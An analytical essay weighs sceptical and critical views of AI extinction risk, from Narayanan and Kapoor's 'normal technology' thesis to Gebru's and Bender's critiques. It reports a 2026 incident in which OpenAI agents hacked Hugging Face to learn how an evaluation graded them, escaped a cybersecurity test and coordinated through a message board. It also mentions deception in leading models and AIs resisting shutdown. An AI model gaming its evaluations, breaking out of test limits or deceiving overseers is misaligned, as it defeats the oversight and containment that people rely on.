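The most developed version of the sceptical case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They argue that the probability of extinction by AI cannot be reliably estimated. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no record of events similar to extinction by AI and no precise model of it. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgment, and their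 estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom, for example by requiring a licence to develop certain models, because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Their point about probabilities gives equally good reason to distrust Hubinger's 10% estimate and any estimate near zero.

The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody has any idea how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is, he argues, it is many technical innovations away, and making language models bigger will not be nearly enough. AI companies reply that their models will work out the rest by programming better versions of themselves, which Newport calls a "warmed-over version" of an idea futurists have promoted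 since the 1960s.

But an old idea can still be right. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that developers have found it hard to predict what larger models would be able to do. Companies could therefore build something dangerous without first knowing how. Newport's argument depends on a limit to what AI companies can achieve, and further progress could undermine it. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

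### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should control, now and for the foreseeable future. Electricity and the internet are normal in this sense, so the word does not mean minor. When readers took it that way, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They pointed out that "AI psychosis", a harm linked to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted, had not happened.

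Their argument begins with speed. Inventing a method, such as the large language model, is different from building a useful product with it, and people then have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. Methods can improve suddenly, but products take longer wherever errors have serious consequences. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unfinished cars on the road. Adoption can take longer still. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

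Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar obstacles. Organizations leave much of what they know unwritten, so software cannot learn it by reading. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. Test results can also make AI seem more useful than it is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recall, which language models are good at, and is a poor measure of the ability to prepare a legal filing.

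One statistic seems to count against this view. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% had taken up personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a chatbot costs far less to try than a PC did to buy, and that the comparison doesn't account for how many hours people spend using each.

The other main part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is a distinction between capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but have far more power because they have better tools and knowledge. People who fear superintelligence expect more capable AI systems to acquire more power, and that power to lead to a loss of control. They doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from acquiring power, so they concentrate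 on alignment, which means getting powerful systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep systems from acquiring that power by limiting what even a very capable system can reach.

They borrow many of the methods from older fields of engineering. Operators can give a system access only to what its task requires, install automatic cut-outs, monitor it as it works, and make its actions reversible. None of this requires a person to approve every decision, which they think would either make the system useless or lead the person to approve decisions without reviewing them.

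They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, or teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more for safety, because a system that could talk its operators into anything would soon get past the limits they had set.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is sufficient. The argument from slow adoption does have a gap. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganize around AI, which would limit both the good and the harm it does there. But their slow adoption would not limit the damage a system could cause from inside the laboratory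 where its developers were testing it.

### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this picture to four kinds of danger, including accidents. They think the companies that build and use AI should be responsible for preventing accidents, and that most will have good reason to, because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be good business. Regulation should cover the rest. They admit an exception for a company so large that its failure could cause civilization to collapse, such as one whose AI agent ran almost every consumer device. They regard that concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident.

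In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe arms races, in which competitors cut corners on safety to keep up, as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies all cut corners until regulation made them bear the costs of poor safety. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than its rivals, while regulators revoked Cruise's licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They give social media as a counterexample, because competition from TikTok pushed other companies towards feeds driven by recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to respond, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

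"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries are unlikely to race to deploy unsafe AI, because the country that deploys it suffers most of the accidents. It compares this with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But the paper leaves military AI out of its analysis, so its argument does not cover a war that begins with a false missile warning.

On misuse, some proponents of this view doubt that developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, because the harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They argue that the main defences therefore have to be outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers, and checks on people who order biological materials. AI can strengthen these defences by finding weaknesses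 before attackers do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most sceptical about catastrophic misalignment. The standard example is an AI told to make paperclips that takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask readers to imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system that took orders so literally would fail at simple tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

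An AI might behave well during testing and wait until it had enough power to pursue its own goals. Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect people to keep the advantage because people can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect deception.

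"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it was not, and the 2% reflected uncertainty in their measurements, which further observation removed. By contrast, if an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, most of the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, and more research will not remove it.

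The distinction is useful, but it does not justify ignoring speculative risks. Astronomers kept watching YR4 because a 2% chance of impact was worth worrying about, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want more research to reduce the uncertainty about AI. The comparison is also incomplete, because tracking an asteroid does not make it more likely to hit, while the surest way to find out whether a very capable AI system would seize power is to build one, which could create the danger.

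### The checkpoints argument

Other sceptics focus on the number of chances people would have to stop a takeover. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) the psychologist Steven Pinker imagined a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody could tamper with and recommended a simple defence: "don't build one." In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked whether people would not notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind such remarks roughly as follows:

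1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building it at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At each checkpoint people have an opportunity to prevent the danger or reduce it.
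4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, rejects the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian is thought to have helped cause a mass extinction, and many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. One species wipes out another by competing with it for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. Richards and colleagues argue that AI cannot do any of these on its own. Because people supply AI's electricity and chips, a superintelligence would presumably want to keep people alive. It could manage without people only if mining, shipping, power plants and chip factories all ran without human labour, and robotics is advancing much more slowly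 than software.

They consider extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely but not impossible, and they accept that a flawed AI in a nuclear weapons system could kill millions, but they oppose making extinction a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They compare the case for doing so to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any probability above zero outweighs every other problem, but people don't set priorities this way. Governments spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, for example. This objection works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but Hubinger's estimate is 10%, so against him they need their other argument, that extinction is very unlikely.

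Swoboda and colleagues object that all the checkpoints after the first depend on the adversary being weak. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people, and hack into weapons facilities that nobody had given it access to. It could also copy itself to many places and become so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. Richards and colleagues foresaw that an AI might manipulate people into helping it, but their remedy was the kind of training and software that protects people from phishing. That may be adequate against today's fraudsters, but it offers little protection against an AI that can out-argue anyone.

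The first checkpoint, not building the system, looks better to Swoboda and colleagues, but it depends on developers recognizing that they are about to build something dangerous and then agreeing to stop. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no major laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

The objection has its own weakness, because it starts with a superintelligence that already has every ability in the definition, whereas the world will probably meet less capable systems first. Some of those may be dangerous but still clumsy enough to catch, while people could still use most of the checkpoints. The two sides therefore differ partly over how long that stage would last. They also differ over whether people would use the opportunities they had, since the third premise is only that those opportunities exist. By 2023 Schmidt himself was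 warning of an existential risk, though more from malicious people than from a rogue superintelligence.

Pinker (2026) remains sceptical. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his reply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI fills the prairies and icecaps with factories, kills most people within hours using biological weapons, and sends drones to kill the few survivors. Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker observes that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors considered the most likely year when they published, was only about six weeks away. But as he also says, their median estimates were later, and the killing in the story takes place in mid-2030. An uneventful 2027 would count against their timetable but would not show that the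 sequence of events is impossible.

### Extinction by 2030, and who can forecast it

Gary Marcus dismisses human extinction from AI only on a five-year timescale. Coxon had told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years, and Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody needed to worry about that particular scenario. Marcus defended Coxon against false claims about Coxon's career and thought some of Coxon's statements were true, some speculative and some outside Coxon's expertise. He also wrote that AI was already causing harm and posed many real risks, and that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

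*AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in October Marcus expected AI to cause deaths and considered the White House's reliance on companies to police themselves inadequate. This is consistent with his denial of extinction, because killing every human being is vastly harder than killing some. But his denial covers only the years to 2030, less than half of the decade that Hubinger's estimate refers to, so it answers Coxon's date well but does little to address worries about 2035.

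Philip Ball asks why people believed Coxon and Hubinger. He points out that their claims were not new, and he thinks people assumed that those who build a technology must know best. As an example, he describes a *Newsnight* appearance by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. When Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god."

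Ball is right that training a language model does not teach anyone how governments, armies or epidemics behave, and a forecast of extinction depends on all of these. An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's guide partly supports him. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the next five years. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but, as he has conceded, his predictions about its effects on society were not. This suggests that AI specialists' forecasts of what the systems will be able to do may deserve more trust than their forecasts of the effects on the world.

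The same doubt applies to experts who offer reassurance, such as Ng on killer robots or Schmidt on turning off the computers. Insiders also know things outsiders do not, especially how carefully their companies handle new systems, which had proved very important by late 2026.

### What the AI of 2026 has overtaken

Several older arguments for dismissing a takeover rested on the assumption that AI could not plan, act over many steps or get into real computer systems. AI agents now do all three, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Ng said in 2015 that he saw no path to an AI that would turn evil. That may have been reasonable then, but anyone repeating it now would have to explain why agents like these are not on such a path.

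Narayanan and Kapoor's argument was never so simple, but it also needed revision. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, before releasing it, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are, and so underestimated how quickly it could become good at hacking.

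The first two admissions affect the core of the 2025 argument. In their guide they had written that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and the story of the paperclip robot depended on a badly behaved system failing its tests harmlessly. But in 2026 the agents did the damage during the tests. Unreliability was also less of a safeguard than it seemed, because a hacker can fail repeatedly and needs to succeed only once, unlike a self-driving car, which has to be right almost every time.

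Kapoor and Narayanan still think their main claims hold up. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI had not used adequate ones. They accept that control is unsolved but are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace with AI's abilities given enough investment. They would put additional money into control rather than alignment, and into defences against specific dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, because they do not accept that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself.

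They also say that the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, the idea that dangerous behaviour becomes visible while it is still far from causing serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. This is evidence that warnings can come early, but people can observe only the misbehaviour they catch. Many AI safety researchers expect later agents to learn to reason covertly, and then a lack of visible incidents would no longer be reassuring.

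In *It's worse*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) changed his mind more than Kapoor and Narayanan did. He had been an optimist who wanted to wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down, because he thought an AI powerful enough to be dangerous would also be very useful. After reading an analysis by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, of the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that the evidence had arrived much sooner than he had imagined and that there were no good options for dealing with it.

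| Premise | Who relied on it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly behaved systems fail their tests before they can do damage | Narayanan and Kapoor | Overtaken; agents did damage during tests |
| Companies have enough incentive to take basic precautions | Narayanan and Kapoor | Too optimistic, as they now say |
| People will notice a dangerous AI | Schmidt | True of the incidents so far; uncertain for more capable systems |
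| AI needs people to run mines, power plants and chip factories | Richards and colleagues | Still true |
| Organizations take years to adapt to a new technology | Narayanan and Kapoor | Still plausible, but no protection against damage before release |
| Nobody has a sound basis for a probability of extinction | Narayanan and Kapoor | Still true, but no evidence that the probability is low |

AI's dependence on human labour is the best remaining reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the next few years. Agents that can break into computers still cannot keep a power grid running or make their own chips. An AI that needed these things would have a reason to wait before it turned on people, which would give them more time to act. This dependence would not protect people from an AI that caused a catastrophe by mistake, or from other people who used an AI to cause one.

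### Why experts disagree

Estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a large survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents gave a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. Hubinger's figure is therefore not unusual among AI researchers, but that does not make it reliable, because their estimates are unsupported guesses.

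Severin Field wanted to know what explained such differences. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from earlier interviews with experts, and said how familiar they were with various technical terms.

The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents regarded AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others regarded it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The respondents split over several of the premises that sceptics rely on:

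- 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 and safety researchers 1.29.
- 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists. Most of the rest would presumably sympathize with Newport's doubts, or at least be unsure.
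- 42% thought that such AI was too far away to be worth worrying about.
- 43% said that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, but 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

That last overlap matters for the dismissal claim. Experts who think the danger exaggerated do not necessarily want researchers to set it aside.

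Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to a step in the takeover argument, the claim that an AI will tend to resist being switched off whatever its goal. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which contradicts his table.) He concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better.

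Ignorance may well explain some of the scepticism, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear a catastrophe are more likely to read about it. The sample is also weak. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the work. They were also slightly less familiar than the others with ordinary machine learning, so each group knew less about the other's subject. When Field ran the survey, before the agent attacks of 2026, 37% of respondents still expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own.

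## The view that talk of extinction serves AI companies and hides present harm

Some critics ask who gains when the public fears an AI takeover and who gets hurt in the meantime, and spend little time on whether a takeover is possible. Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, who both helped write the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, have argued this way for years. So have the sociologist Alex Hanna, Gebru's colleague at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, who left Google and became president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal.

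People who hold this view make four separate claims. They argue that AI is already hurting people, that warnings of its immense power advertise it, that the companies describing the danger also shape the rules, and that saying a model "went rogue" excuses the company that built it.

### People harmed now

In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, Belshaw quotes Whittaker as saying that AI systems already threaten low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that threats to everyone else don't matter until then. Gebru met a similar attitude in 2015, when she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. She told Duran that Musk said climate change would not kill every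 single human, but AI could.

Extinction would kill low-wage workers too, so people who fear it are not thinking only of the privileged. Whittaker's objection is strongest against people who would put off dealing with present harm. How many people do that is a separate question.

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Bender said in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) that AI was harming the environment, workers, education and healthcare. She wanted regulators to hear from people who can describe what a data centre has done to their community, or what happened when their boss decided a machine could do their job.

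The list also includes deaths in war. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, discusses a Russian drone with AI guidance that killed three Ukrainian civilians that summer. Despite the headline, Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because someone had designed it to home in on gas tanks and fired it towards a particular petrol station. He also points out that an Israeli weapon called the Harpy could already find and destroy air-defence radars by itself. The Russians' use of a widely available Nvidia chip and the civilian deaths did strike him as new.

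Two of the best-documented cases of software harming large numbers of people involve government benefits. In the Netherlands, parents can claim back part of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. From the mid-2000s until 2019, officials wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, according to an early official estimate, and later counts were higher. A missing document or a small unpaid share of the fees could cost a family its whole allowance for the year, so many owed tens of thousands of euros. Mark Rutte's government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

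AI played a part from 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score between 0 and 1. Applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. An official then checked the riskiest applications by hand, without being told why they had scored so high. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality discriminatory and in 2021 fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. But the model only helped to choose whom to check. Officials had begun reclaiming everything over small mistakes before the model existed, and for years the courts agreed with them.

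Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, calculated welfare debts with simple arithmetic and no machine learning. People on benefits reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. The software divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other half. The year's A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the student seems to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The government then demanded money back unless the student could find old payslips to prove the software wrong.

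Before the scheme, staff had followed up about 20,000 such mismatches a year, and at its peak the scheme produced about that many notices a week. Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023, after hearing from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves. In 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million in compensation.

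Both cases are strong evidence that officials can hurt large numbers of people with simple software when the victims have to prove their innocence, but they are much weaker evidence about AI. A law on chatbots or the most capable models would not have stopped Robodebt, but a rule that officials must prove a debt before collecting it would have.

NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary from an American education policy centre, recounts a related complaint that Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, made in 2024. He criticised progressive academics who denounce the harm technology does and then study the latest hyped invention, which hardly anyone uses yet. Researchers who started with AI could easily have missed Robodebt, which they would have found quickly if they had started with the people in pain.

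### Fear as advertising

Vinsel is better known for the word "criti-hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* traces the word to 2021 and illustrates it with what the writer Cory Doctorow calls Mark Zuckerberg's "mind-control ray". Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta's technology is amazingly good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds accepts this claim and presents it as a danger, which reinforces the sales pitch to investors.

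Vinsel applied the word to academics and journalists. Bender and Gebru make a similar point about warnings from the companies themselves. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 BBC article in which Bender called such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She said the companies were telling people to look away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

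Gebru gave her fullest account in an October interview with the Shanghai news site The Paper, reposted by the financial portal 东方财富网 as *随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁：别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026). She said the companies describe a kind of machine god that will end disease and solve climate change if the right people control it, and bring catastrophe if the wrong people do. Either way, customers and governments hear that the product is extraordinarily powerful. She told Duran that the companies had stepped up this talk because they were about to go public and wanted defence contracts.

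Whether talk of extinction is hype depends on how powerful the systems are. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) recommends an interview in which the engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticizes Anthropic's "purposely vague language" about its Mythos model. A vague claim is hard to check, which is a good reason to ask the company for evidence, but it may still be true.

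Warning that a product is dangerous is also an odd way to advertise it. The warning may attract an army or an investor who takes danger as a sign of power, but a hospital or a bank has little reason to buy software that its maker says might escape human control.

### "The AI Con" and the shared belief

Bender and Hanna made the broader case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They call people who fear advanced AI "Doomers" and people who promote it "Boosters", and describe them as two sides of the same coin. They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will be good for humanity in the end "if we play our cards right". Bender and Hanna reject all of these beliefs and consider the evidence for the Doomers' scenarios thin or even nonexistent.

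This explains why Gebru did not welcome the September calls to slow down. She told The Paper that people who talk of slowing AI assume that the only way to develop it is with giant models in giant data centres, and that the only choice left is how fast to do so. She would like small organizations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. She favours taking time to test systems properly, but doubts that this is what the companies mean by "slow".

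The description of the coin fits some company heads well, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who have both predicted enormous benefits and warned of disaster while building ever more capable systems. It fits badly for people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for an international ban on building superintelligence, which would make no sense if they thought it inevitable. They also expect superintelligence to kill everyone, so they can hardly think that a little more care in building it would make it turn out well.

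The two groups do share the belief that AI can become autonomous and powerful, but opponents can share a belief because it is true. People who wanted nuclear power and people who feared nuclear war agreed that splitting atoms releases a great deal of energy. Bender and Hanna therefore still need their separate argument that there is little evidence for the belief, which was easier to make in 2025, before hundreds of AI agents had broken into another company's computers.

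### What a motive can show

AI companies may profit from fear, but that doesn't determine whether the danger is real, just as an insurance salesman's commission doesn't affect the chance of a flood. Because the salesman profits from worry, a homeowner should discount his sales talk and then check a flood map. Critics of AI have interests too. Bender and colleagues put *The AI Con* at the top of their reading list and encourage readers to order Gebru's forthcoming book, and neither fact counts against what the books argue.

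The commercial explanation also leaves out many of the people who give warnings. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million as a result. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. In September 2026, *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经日报, reported that a Google DeepMind researcher had joined the warnings, and that people close to the most advanced models were leaving big companies for independent safety organizations.

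Gebru explains these people differently. In the interview with The Paper, she compared the belief in an AI apocalypse to a secular religion and said she doesn't believe anything that people from these companies claim. If they have evidence, she says, they should publish papers, data and code so that other scientists can check them. This is a good standard for claims about what a model can do, but it is too strict for someone reporting that an employer is careless, because the employer usually owns the data and code.

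It is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings are marketing, since a person who sincerely expects the end of the world is not inventing the danger to sell software. Gebru can reply that people most easily believe what benefits them financially, and that may well be true of some executives. Such a motive makes their sincerity less reassuring, but it doesn't show whether they are wrong.

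A simple commercial motive does not easily explain events in the autumn of 2026. Even Lennard, who found the timing of the warnings suspicious, noted that AI shares fell in the days after them. This is only indirect evidence, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded yet, and an executive might accept a brief fall to get favourable rules. Lennard also argued that those who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

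Gebru suggested that the coming share sales were a reason for the warnings. Later, in October and November, she said the companies were using safety as an excuse to delay selling shares because they were not ready. Anthropic went public two weeks after her interview with Duran appeared. Her account is difficult to test because it explains both a sale and a delay by the same motive.

### Who writes the rules

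On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were among those who briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, according to a caption to Goodman's interview with Gebru. Gebru told The Paper that the White House ceremony for the voluntary safety standards, held six days later, was a show. In her view, the public should fear the lack of real regulation, not a fictional existential risk. Bender also told KIRO 7 she feared that the money pouring into AI would buy influence over officials and steer them towards hypothetical dangers.

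The phrase "regulatory capture" refers to two accusations. One is that big AI companies want strict safety rules because small rivals could not afford to follow them. The big companies' record counts against this. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train take precautions against catastrophic harm. The bill targeted the biggest companies, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious support, before the governor vetoed it. The following year Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped to fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes many state laws on AI.

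Gebru accuses the companies of wanting to police themselves, and the same record supports her. A company that tells the public its product may be catastrophic, and then fights a bill meant to prevent catastrophes, is asking to be trusted instead of regulated. The companies' conduct is not evidence against the danger. Many people who fear extinction supported SB 1047 and were angry about the veto.

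Gebru also doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei has proposed placing inside AI companies would be independent. Her example is METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. She says that METR gets money from effective altruists, whose movement takes extinction by AI seriously, and that these funders include Jaan Tallinn, who led an early round of investment in Anthropic. She also says that the evaluators and the companies' staff move in the same social circles. She would prefer that experienced security engineers examine the companies' practices.

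Shared donors and friends do not make METR's findings false. But even honest accountants may not audit companies in which they own shares. The case for independent inspectors is stronger still if AI companies are as dangerous as their own leaders say.

### Who is responsible when a model "goes rogue"

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they built a kind of message board to communicate with one another. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) recounts that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called them a "civilization" and nicknamed individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published by Cybernetic Forests, responded to headlines about "rogue AI". Gebru asks whether anyone would say that a bridge decided to collapse. When a bridge falls, investigators ask who designed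 it, who inspected it and who kept it open.

She told The Paper that OpenAI's researchers had trained models to exploit weaknesses and then tested them on it, and the models did what they had been trained to do. She said proper isolation from the internet would have contained them. Khlaaf, who works at the AI Now Institute and was once a safety engineer at OpenAI, likewise says in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the attack. She argues that talk of a model with its own intentions helps OpenAI escape blame and makes its product look powerful. An expert in The Meteor's *Robots Gone Wild* also objects that OpenAI can talk about its technology as though it were not completely responsible for it.

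The bridge comparison works well for assigning blame but poorly for engineering, because a bridge does not try a second route when somebody blocks the first. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos says that AI models will pursue a goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. An engineer containing such a system must anticipate what it will try next, as a zookeeper does. Cappos also blames competition, which gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own. An accurate account of the attack therefore has to include both the agents' behaviour and the company's carelessness.

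AI may be better compared to a dog. If a dog gets out through a hole in the fence and bites a neighbour, the owner is still responsible for the fence, even though the dog found the hole. Most people who warn of extinction would accept that AI companies are responsible in the same way. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, his complaint was about the companies.

The argument about responsibility therefore holds even if AI systems are becoming autonomous, and it applies well beyond one hacking incident. The Paper asked Gebru about American press reports that a military AI system had wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. A crew was preparing to intercept the ship when an officer realized at the last moment that AI had written the report and that it was wrong. Gebru blamed belief in a machine god for the use of such systems where lives are at stake. She would hold accountable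 the people who prepared to act on unverified intelligence, and also the company if its marketing was misleading.

She also asked whether a company whose chatbot tells a child something dangerous will reply that the chatbot said it, not the company. Air Canada made a similar argument after its chatbot gave a grieving customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about discounted fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$800.

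Responsibility will be harder to assign when nobody could easily have predicted what a system did. Sparrow argued in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*, that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander for its choices, and that this is a reason not to use such weapons. A similar problem arises in ordinary negligence cases, where a company's liability often depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm. A company might then benefit from persuading a judge that its model had acted in a way no one expected. Legislators could prevent this by making developers liable for certain kinds of damage whether or not they were careless. In the meantime, the executives' own warnings may help the people who sue them, because a company that has said for years that its models could escape human control will find it hard to argue that it could not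 have foreseen the harm.

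## The view that ordinary failures can add up to catastrophe

Gebru and the people she criticizes usually treat present harm and extinction as separate subjects. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about AI were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, cites the remark as an example of a division she rejects. She is one of several researchers who think that manipulation, surveillance, lost jobs and careless automation could build up until humanity could not recover, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They disagree about how capable AI would have to become and what would make the damage permanent.

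### Weak societies

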